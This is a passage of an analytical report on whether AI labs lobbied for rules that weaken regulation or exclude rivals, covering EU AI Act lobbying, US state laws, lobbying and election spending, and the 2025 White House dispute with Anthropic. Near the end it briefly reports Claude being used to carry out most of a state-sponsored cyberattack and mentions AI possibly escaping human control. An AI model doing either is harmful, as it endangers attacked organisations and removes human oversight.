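Nobody outside government knows exactly what the labs asked British ministers for in 2023, but their lobbying in Brussels, Washington and the American states is better documented. If the labs warn of catastrophe to keep competitors out, we would expect them to ask lawmakers for strict rules that hurt smaller rivals. If the warnings are mostly for show, we would expect the labs to ask for softer rules than their speeches suggest. Most of the documented requests are for softer rules, though Anthropic's record is different.

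### OpenAI in Brussels

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or grades students. A company that sells one has to document it, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because people can use the same model to write poems or screen job applicants. In 2022 France, which was then chairing the negotiations between EU governments, proposed extending the law to such models.

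OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and the company sent a seven-page white paper that September. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and revealed it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. By the time the article appeared, Altman had spent a month touring world capitals and calling for AI regulation.

OpenAI told the officials that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The French draft exempted developers that ruled out such uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would encourage companies not to look for misuse. It proposed exempting developers that regularly assessed the danger and took reasonable steps to reduce it.

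The objection was good because a rule that penalises knowledge discourages research. But OpenAI also wrote that it already took protective measures and believed it would qualify for the basic exemption. Its proposed wording would therefore have freed it from the high-risk duties if it kept doing roughly what it already did.

The proposal might also have been harder on open-weight developers. OpenAI said that because customers used GPT-3 through its servers, it could review them and stop repeated abuse. Open-weight developers don't have that control. This is only weak evidence of regulatory capture that keeps competitors out, because the white paper never mentions open models and a regulator might have accepted lighter precautions from their developers.

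OpenAI made three other requests for narrower rules:

- It opposed an amendment in the European Parliament that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text for a human's. This would have covered much of what GPT-3 produced. OpenAI preferred to rely on the Act's labelling rules.
- It wanted to make safety updates without a new conformity assessment each time. If an update turned out to be harmful, the developer would withdraw it and have it assessed.
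- It wanted the hiring and education categories to cover systems that affect someone's prospects, but not those that help to draft job descriptions or exam questions.

The request about safety updates would probably have helped the public too, because labs could have fixed dangerous faults without waiting for paperwork. OpenAI also supported a faster way to add new high-risk uses to the law, which would have strengthened it, and a power to remove old ones.

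Parliament's June 2023 version left out the amendment on human-like text. It created a separate category for "foundation models" with fewer duties, which OpenAI told Perrigo it supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but others had asked for it too. In the same month as the white paper, ten industry associations, including one for start-ups, urged lawmakers to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act (BSA, *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*). The American government argued that the risk-management duties would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible for developers of general-purpose AI, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Industry pressure may well have changed the text, but nobody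 can say how much of the change was due to OpenAI. OpenAI avoided the high-risk class but not regulation, because the final Act of 2024 put duties on general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful.

Perrigo reported that Google and Microsoft had argued for placing the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build the underlying model. Because many of the companies that apply it are smaller, such a rule would shift costs from large firms to small ones. But the small firms would more often be the labs' customers than their competitors, so the rule wouldn't do much to protect a lab from new entrants.

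OpenAI sent its white paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licences. The two requests are compatible, because the white paper was about products already on sale and the licences were for much more capable models. Still, it was convenient for OpenAI to want strict rules for future models and light ones for the models it was selling, a combination that AI ethics scholars complain about.

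### Altman's reversal

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, and Altman said it "would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Two years earlier he had wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences.

Cruz phrased his question in a way that encouraged that answer, and Altman spent much of his reply on training data, infrastructure and chips, not on safety tests. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He was also less supportive of a government role than the other witnesses. When asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set AI standards, the executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft all said yes, while Altman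 said, "I don't think we need it."

Microsoft had also changed its position, though this got less attention. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, published a policy blueprint that proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. This proposal fits the theory that companies seek regulation to keep out competitors at least as well as Altman's does, because Microsoft is one of the few companies that own such data centres. At the 2025 hearing Smith agreed with Altman and warned against approval requirements "including at state levels".

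In those two years, a new administration that disliked regulation had taken office, and Chinese developers had released strong open-weight models. Altman told the senators that OpenAI would release an open model that summer, so strict licensing might have applied to one of its own products. He may also have changed his mind, as he said. If he had wanted licences to keep rivals out, he gave up on them just as more rivals were arriving. His reversal casts doubt on his 2023 testimony, but also on the claim that OpenAI had a lasting strategy of capturing regulation to keep rivals out.

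### The AI Action Plan and the moratorium

Early in 2025 the White House asked for comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. In its March submission, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and receive protection from state AI laws in return. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and argued that developers shouldn't be responsible for their customers' misuse. Meta defended open-weight models and asked the government to confirm that copyright law allows training on public data.

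These requests would have weakened regulation. Preemption would have spared both small and large developers, but the largest labs had the most to gain because many of the state bills on catastrophic risk applied only to them.

In its submission, OpenAI also made one of the plainest requests by any lab to keep a competitor out. It called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-controlled" and suggested that the United States and its allies ban models produced in China. DeepSeek had released a cheap open-weight model in January that rivalled OpenAI's, so the request is close to Stigler's butter and margarine example. But OpenAI based it on security and privacy rather than fear of extinction, and a ban would have protected small American developers too.

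Anthropic asked for stricter export controls on chips, which would also hold back Chinese competitors. It didn't ask for preemption. It wanted the government to expand its ability to test American and foreign models for threats to national security, which would mean more scrutiny of Anthropic's own products.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some kinds of funding, and it encouraged open-weight models. The administration already favored both policies, so the plan is poor evidence that any company persuaded it.

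Meanwhile, House Republicans had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep this moratorium. It would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal law. Carpenter and Moss associate this use of preemption with capture that weakens regulation.

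Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the moratorium in a New York Times article, calling it "far too blunt". He wanted a national transparency standard, which he said could then override state laws. So Anthropic was open to preemption, but wanted Congress to pass a federal rule first. The House had already passed the moratorium, and four of the largest technology companies in the world supported it. But state attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

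### The state transparency laws

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that the state treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a testing agreement with the federal government. The proposal would have saved OpenAI from doing similar work twice, but also let voluntary commitments substitute for a state law. It would have helped companies that had signed, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, more than Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code.

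Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, it was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Meta called the law a positive step. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill, so a member could oppose it through the association without doing so under its own name.

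New York's RAISE Act divided the industry in a similar way. The AI Alliance, which includes Meta, campaigned against it. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, and both also wanted a federal law. By then, a super PAC partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it would oppose the congressional campaign of the bill's sponsor.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws that the company helped to pass. Anthropic probably gave up little by supporting SB 315, since California's law already required it to publish its safety practices. For the same reason, a similar duty in a third state would have done little to raise any barrier to new companies.

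### Where Anthropic differs

Anthropic has asked for binding rules more consistently than the other four companies, but it has also tried to soften some of them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned agency and to stop the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic requested, which weakened the bill for every developer it covered.

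Anthropic didn't initially support RAISE either. When New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. The sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that the bill didn't apply to small companies. Clark may have misread it, or he may have been using small companies to argue against a burden on Anthropic. Either way, a lab that wanted to hurt start-ups would be unlikely to object that a bill's fines could endanger them.

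Anthropic's support for exempting smaller developers is better evidence that it was not seeking rules to keep new companies out of the market. The Decoder reported that Clark told critics simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". Anthropic's proposed federal transparency standard, published in July 2025, would have covered only the largest developers. Anthropic could still have wanted to burden its large competitors, some of which published less about safety than it did.

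Anthropic also endorsed duties that it already largely met, such as publishing a safety policy, which tells us little about its motives.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory third-party tests of models above a compute threshold, with government power to block a release. He argued that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were unclear, but that the risks had now arrived. His proposal is much closer to licensing than anything Anthropic had supported in 2025. Altman, by contrast, moved away from licensing between 2023 and 2025.

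### The requests side by side

OpenAI's position moved again in 2026. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* quotes its April call for regulation "not to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture", but to protect children, reduce national security risks and encourage innovation. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. It has also endorsed AI bills in California, where in 2025 it had asked for voluntary agreements to count as compliance. A mandatory national rule would be stricter than voluntary promises, but it could weaken regulation overall if it overrode state laws that demanded more.

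| Company | Public position | Request to lawmakers | Date and source | Effect on the rule, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI needs oversight "beyond industry alone" | Keep general-purpose models out of the EU's high-risk class | September 2022, white paper (Perrigo) | Weaker for model developers |
| OpenAI | Powerful models could do serious harm | Licences above a capability threshold | May 2023, Senate testimony | Stronger, mainly for leading labs; a possible barrier to open-weight rivals |
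| OpenAI | "Some policy is good" | Protection from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation | March 2025, Action Plan submission | Weaker for all developers covered by state laws |
| OpenAI | State and federal rules should match | Let other commitments count as compliance with California's rules | August 2025, letter to Newsom | Weaker for companies that had signed them |
| OpenAI | Rules shouldn't entrench incumbents | Mandatory national safety rules | September 2026, Reuters | Stronger than voluntary promises; unclear if they replace state laws |
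| Anthropic | Developers should prepare for catastrophic risks | No penalties before harm under SB 1047 | July 2024, letter to legislators | Weaker for all developers covered |
| Anthropic | The public should see how labs manage risk | Pass SB 53 | September 2025, The Decoder | Stronger for large developers, including Anthropic |
| Anthropic | The risks have arrived | Mandatory tests and power to block releases | June 2026, Amodei | Stronger for developers above a compute threshold |
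| Google | AI is "too important not to regulate" | Put the EU's strictest duties on companies that apply AI | By June 2023, Perrigo | Weaker for model developers, with the burden on their customers |
| Google | The same | Override state laws on frontier models | March 2025, Action Plan submission | Weaker for frontier developers |
| Meta | Open models make AI safer | Keep the ten-year moratorium on state laws | June 2025, Financial Times | Weaker for all developers |
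| Microsoft | The most capable models need safeguards | Licences for models and data centres | May 2023, policy blueprint | Stronger; a possible barrier to firms without licensed data centres |
| Microsoft | Government should help to set standards | No approval requirements, including in the states | May 2025, Lima-Strong | Weaker for all developers |

The record fits capture that weakens rules better than capture that keeps out competitors. All of Google's and Meta's requests were for weaker rules, and so were most of OpenAI's. The main exceptions are the licensing proposals of 2023, OpenAI's request for a ban on Chinese models, and Anthropic's recent request for mandatory tests. But a request for weaker rules isn't proof of capture. Some of the rules may have been bad, and the companies lost the fight over the moratorium.

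### What the documents leave out

The public sees only some of the labs' lobbying documents. Perrigo could publish OpenAI's white paper because the company sent it to an institution that has to answer requests for documents, and a journalist requested it. Other labs may have sent similar papers that nobody has requested. Journalists are also more likely to publish a document that contradicts a company's speeches than one that repeats them, so the labs may look more two-faced than they are.

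Meetings leave even less of a record. According to the Commission's record of its June 2022 meeting with OpenAI, the company was worried that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk. An official with direct knowledge of the contact told Perrigo that OpenAI seemed afraid of "overregulation" but never explained what good regulation would look like. People outside the meeting know about that omission only because the official described it.

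Formal comments to regulators are easier to study. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, looking for signs of "information capture", in which companies gain influence by overwhelming officials with technical material. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and legal sources at about three times the rate, so companies may be leaving detailed legal argument to their associations.

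This counts against the idea that businesses overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments. It is weaker evidence about the labs, because Tran and colleagues grouped all kinds of businesses together and didn't record whether a comment asked for stricter or looser rules. They also couldn't measure whether the comments changed anything, since many of the proposals never became regulations.

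Companies can also make their real requests outside their public statements. Federal lobbying reports list the bills that a company discussed with Congress, but not which side it took. A report can therefore show that a lab lobbied on preemption, but not whether it asked for a strong federal standard or none at all.

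## Where does the AI industry's political money go?

Each side of the capture dispute accuses the other of buying policy. Lobbying reports show how much a company spent but not what it asked Congress for, and campaign finance records show spending on elections. Large technology companies spend far more than the AI labs on federal lobbying, though much of that money has nothing to do with AI. In the 2026 midterm elections, the main group supporting stricter AI rules spent about as much as the main group opposing them.

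### What a lobbying report contains

Organisations that lobby the US federal government must report their lobbying every quarter. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), they must estimate their spending to the nearest $10,000, describe the issues and bills they discussed, and name their lobbyists and the agencies they contacted. The estimate includes fees to outside lobbying firms, the share of trade association dues that pays for lobbying, and travel costs such as a chief executive's plane ticket to Washington if the trip was to lobby officials.

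The descriptions can be vague. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the AI National Security Safeguards Act, followed only by "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". Journalists sometimes learn more from people involved. Albergotti (2025) relied on two unnamed sources to report in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against overriding state AI laws.

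OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's definition of spending, which leaves out lobbying of state officials and advertisements that urge voters to contact their representatives. This is a large gap because states have passed most of the binding American rules on frontier AI. Some of the missing activity appears in state records. In January, for instance, OpenAI (2026) told California's secretary of state that it sponsors a committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition.

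Nvidia instead reports its lobbying spending under the tax code's definition, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the public. Companies that use this definition can't subtract those costs, so Nvidia's total may be higher than a lab's for the same amount of federal lobbying.

Companies report their yearly lobbying costs to the EU's transparency register in broad bands. These figures cover every issue they lobby EU institutions about and aren't comparable with quarterly American totals.

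### Who spends most on lobbying

The table below gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The 2023 figures come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), except OpenAI's, which is a Financial Times figure cited in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, compiled most of the 2025 totals, which appeared in Raw Story and in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Quartz (2026).

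The second-quarter 2026 figures are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The third-quarter 2026 figures are from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), except Meta's, which is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The last column gives only the usual quarterly minimum for Google and Microsoft, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

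| Company | July–Sept 2023 | All of 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 (full year) | just under 3 | 1.2 | 1.53 | Mostly AI, with copyright and cloud computing |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | 3.1 | 1.97 | 2.11 | Mostly AI, with defence contracts and energy |
| Nvidia | — | almost 5 | 1.25 | 2.15 | Chips, exports, 6G and quantum computing, as well as AI |
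| Meta | 5.1 | 26.29 | nearly 6 | 5.9 | All its business, including privacy and content moderation |
| Google | 3 | 16.62 (Alphabet) | 5.3 (Alphabet) | usually over 3 | All its business |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 10.1 | 3 | at least 2 | All its business |

None of these totals covers AI regulation alone. The labs' totals come closest, but even Anthropic's second-quarter report covers military procurement, health care and power for data centres. Google's figures also vary by source. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts Google's second-quarter spending at $3.57 million, while Issue One's $5.3 million is for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

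The labs' spending has grown much faster than the larger companies'. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's spending rose by about 70% and Nvidia's nearly eightfold, while Alphabet's rose by 12% and Microsoft's fell by 2%. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, spending $5.64 million in the first nine months of 2026 to OpenAI's $3.75 million. But Meta spent more in the third quarter than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined.

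Higher political spending can be a sign of a company in trouble rather than one gaining influence. Axios reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, and that the company's models then went offline and it rushed to negotiate. Some of Anthropic's record spending that quarter may have gone towards getting its products back on sale.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* comes closest to measuring AI lobbying alone. It found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The total excludes companies' in-house lobbyists and includes clients with little interest in safety rules. In 2023, for example, groups that lobbied on AI included the recording industry, Coca-Cola and Major League Baseball.

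Some published totals probably count the same money twice. The watchdog group POGO put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. POGO probably added the fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which the companies' totals already include. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's accounting method, but that can't explain it, because the reported totals add up to $5.79 million whatever method each company used.

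### Two rival political networks

Lobbying costs much less than elections. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that warned of a cartel of AI companies, first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent $120,000 in the quarter it registered. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the firm's two founders later gave $116 million to political campaigns and groups for the 2026 elections, mainly to help Republicans. Only part of that money was related to AI.

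The founders also helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes what it calls a patchwork of state AI rules and wants a lighter national framework. It has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Build American AI, a nonprofit, can run ads on political issues without naming its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna donated $25 million in total, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each donated $12.5 million in 2025.

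Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The larger figure covers the whole network and may include pledges. At least one donor withdrew a planned gift. Brockman cancelled another $25 million in 2026 after OpenAI employees objected.

Public First, co-founded by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Public First Action, part of the Public First network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's share, about $40 million, is more than four times what it reported spending on federal lobbying from January 2025 to September 2026.

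In 2025, Meta created committees for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project, and promised them tens of millions of dollars. The committees support candidates who favour AI development and oppose restrictive state rules. Their spending is separate from Leading the Future's.

### What the money bought in the midterms

The most expensive fight between the two networks was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in a June 2026 Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, and Public First spent $15 million to support him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs".

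Leading the Future claimed a victory, but the candidate with nearly twice as much AI money behind him lost, so the race is poor evidence that money decides elections. His defeat also hurt the winning side. It led safety advocates to organise, and OpenAI's staff later protested over Brockman's donations. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the network in October.

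In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates supported by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First won 10 of 17. Leading the Future's success rate was higher mostly because it had given money to many candidates in safe seats. Several of its riskier choices lost. Committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

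Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. He might have won without that money. The year was very good for Democrats, and several Republicans Public First supported lost.

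Neither network was very active in the autumn. According to HR NEWS, The Intercept found that the two had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By then AI had become unpopular. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said it would do more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Much of the opposition was about electricity bills, so it doesn't necessarily mean support for laws on catastrophic risk.

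Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support in office. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of the group's spending, has called for federal guardrails. Winning candidates may still be more willing to meet their donors, but nobody can yet show that those meetings changed a vote.

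### Did the accused outspend their accusers?

Anthropic didn't come close to outspending its opponents on lobbying. It accounted for about a tenth of what the six companies in the table spent in the second quarter of 2026. The other nine-tenths wasn't all spent against safety rules, since most of the companies lobby on many other subjects, and the reports don't list the companies' positions. OpenAI is especially hard to classify because it asked for protection from state laws in 2025 and for mandatory national safety rules in 2026.

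The election totals are much closer. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Excluding Meta's committees, the side accused of capture appears to have slightly outspent its main accusers. The comparison is uncertain because Public First's total is self-reported and Leading the Future's is a minimum.

The answer is different for the primaries alone. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on them, according to a TechCrunch count reported by UA.News. Subtracting that from The Intercept's total for both networks leaves about $23 million for Public First, though the two outlets may have counted differently. If that figure is right, Public First spent most of its money on other things, possibly including races that weren't close, issue advertisements and gifts to other committees.

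Donors' other political spending makes the comparison more lopsided. Andreessen and Horowitz's $116 million is nearly twice Public First's entire reported spending. The Brockmans gave $50 million over the whole election cycle, also mainly to help Republicans. Donors presumably gave much of this money for other reasons, such as helping the cryptocurrency industry or winning favour with the president, so not all of it should be counted as opposition to AI safety rules.

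OpenAI also makes it hard to divide the money between accused and accusers. LeCun accused OpenAI's Sam Altman and other executives in 2023, but by 2026 the company's president had become one of the largest donors to the campaign against strict AI laws. If OpenAI once wanted rules that kept competitors out, his donations in 2025 and 2026 mostly worked against such rules. He gave as an individual, however, and many OpenAI employees objected.

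Anthropic's $40 million is stronger evidence of effort than any speech by its executives. It shows that the company badly wants certain people in Congress, which would help an accuser prove that it acted deliberately. But it doesn't show whether Anthropic wants them there because it fears AI or because it expects their laws to hurt its competitors. An accuser would also need to identify a law that changed as a result.

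These totals leave out some of the most valuable access to government. Issue One notes that Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang sit on a White House advisory council on AI. It attributes such appointments to money, but the administration already wanted light regulation and may have chosen them because they agreed.

Opponents of regulation also need less success for their money to pay off. A federal bill must pass both chambers of Congress and survive a possible veto, so a determined opponent can often block it with a few allies. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". But his side would ordinarily need the same 60 votes to override state AI laws, which will stay in force if Congress does nothing.

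## Why did White House officials accuse Anthropic in 2025?

The administration that David Sacks joined in 2025 wanted few rules on AI, whether from Congress or the states. By that autumn Anthropic was the large lab that most openly opposed it on state laws, and the two had also quarrelled over chip exports, hiring and party politics. Those quarrels help explain why Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture when he did, but they don't show whether he was right.

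### From Paris to Sacramento

Vice President JD Vance set the tone at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, where he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* approvingly quotes him saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents in this space". Vance also said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

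Vance didn't name a company, or a rule that an incumbent had obtained. His question is still a good one, as long as officials also ask it of incumbents that request fewer rules. Within weeks, OpenAI and Google asked the administration to protect them from state laws.

In May the House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Albergotti reported that Anthropic's lobbying against it had angered White House staff. They had other complaints. Anthropic had hired two of President Biden's AI officials, Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. One of its advisers, Ben Buchanan, reportedly opposed the administration's deal to let Gulf states import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Dario Amodei had also annoyed them by predicting that AI would wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. But Anthropic also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans. Albergotti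 doubted its lobbying would make much difference, because the moratorium already faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts.

Sacks set out his theory a day later in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, an episode of the All-In Podcast, which he co-hosts. He accused Anthropic of turning legitimate concerns into sensational headlines. He linked the company to former Biden officials and to donors from the effective altruism movement, and said this network wanted "global compute governance", meaning national and then international regulation of AI and the chips it runs on. He claimed that before Trump's election, the government was going to pick two or three AI companies as winners, which would build "woke" values into their models in return.

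As evidence of that plan, he cited Biden's executive order on AI, the Biden-era limits on chip exports, and embarrassing pictures from a Google image generator. The order didn't require a licence to build a model, and the export rule created a licensing system mainly for selling chips abroad.

Sacks also said that an Anthropic warning about biological weapons had led to the Bletchley summit and had later been discredited. He cited no source, and the best-known warning, which Amodei gave to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, came a month after Rishi Sunak had announced the summit.

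Sacks's earlier comments about Anthropic's motives weakened the charge he made in October. When a co-host, Chamath Palihapitiya, suggested that Anthropic believed in the dangers only when it was raising money, Sacks answered, "I think they believe it all the time", though he thought the company might time its press releases around funding rounds. Such timing is weak evidence of motive, because a lab that raises money every few months can hardly publish anything far from a round. Amodei's jobs forecast came about three months after one of Anthropic's rounds and three months before the next.

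Sacks accepted that AI might escape human control, but he thought a Chinese victory in the AI race was more likely, at perhaps 30%, and he expected strict rules to help China win. This argument against the policy doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic being dishonest.

In July the Senate removed the moratorium that OpenAI and Google had wanted, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law, and Governor Newsom signed it. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* describes that endorsement as the likely trigger for Sacks's post, and adds that federal agencies were frustrated with Anthropic's own rules.

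Officials had a practical reason to mind one company's dissent. *Anthropic makes waves in DC* quotes an observer as saying that when a major member of an industry publicly says, "It's OK that we get regulated," it becomes harder for everyone else to claim that regulation would be ruinous.

### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, but said that this time the shapes are real creatures, not clothes on a chair. He said he was "deeply afraid". He argued that AI systems are more like something grown than something made, and that they were already contributing code to the tools that would train their successors.

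Clark's policy proposals in the speech were comparatively mild. He wanted labs to listen more to unions, religious leaders and the public, and he urged people to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned AI systems, but he didn't ask for licences. A suspicious reader could still point to his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that "we" should have policy ideas ready when one comes. This shows that he hoped to influence legislation, which is his job, but not that he wanted the legislation to hurt competitors.

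Sacks replied the next day with the post accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering and of causing a "state regulatory frenzy". *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described the post as an escalation of frustration that had been building for months.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, then attacked a wider "AI safety industrial complex". According to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025), he said safety groups had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence. He accused them of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

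The Decoder reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said modest rules now could help AI avoid the reactive, restrictive regulation that nuclear power had faced. A company may well profit from heading off harsher rules, as would its competitors.

Amodei responded on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which listed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, an offer of Claude to the whole federal government for $1, and Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He said the company had opposed only one amendment, the moratorium, which the Senate had rejected almost unanimously. He also said Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with annual revenue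 below $500 million and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them used its models.

The exemption is the strongest evidence against the charge. The Senate vote is weaker evidence than it seems, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The point about customers applies only to start-ups that build on Anthropic's models, whereas a rule designed to keep out competitors would target start-ups that train competing models. A company trying to capture the government would also want the contracts.

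Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm Greylock had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk, who ran a competing lab, endorsed Sacks. By then the argument was more about Trump than about SB 53's requirements.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This was his opinion, based on years of reporting on companies, but Sacks had said much the same in May.

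### LeCun's charge

Yann LeCun made a similar accusation a month later. On 13 November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. Senator Chris Murphy urgently called for regulation in response, and LeCun told him that people were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

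LeCun had some reason to complain about the evidence, since security researchers outside Anthropic also criticised it for publishing few of the technical details needed to check its account. But the report was an odd choice for a campaign against open models, because the hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model. Anthropic advised companies to use AI in their defences and share information about threats, and it didn't ask for limits on open-weight models. Someone could still use the episode to argue for such limits, because Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model couldn't have done. Murphy might have drawn that conclusion on his own.

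### Was Anthropic "principally responsible" for state regulation?

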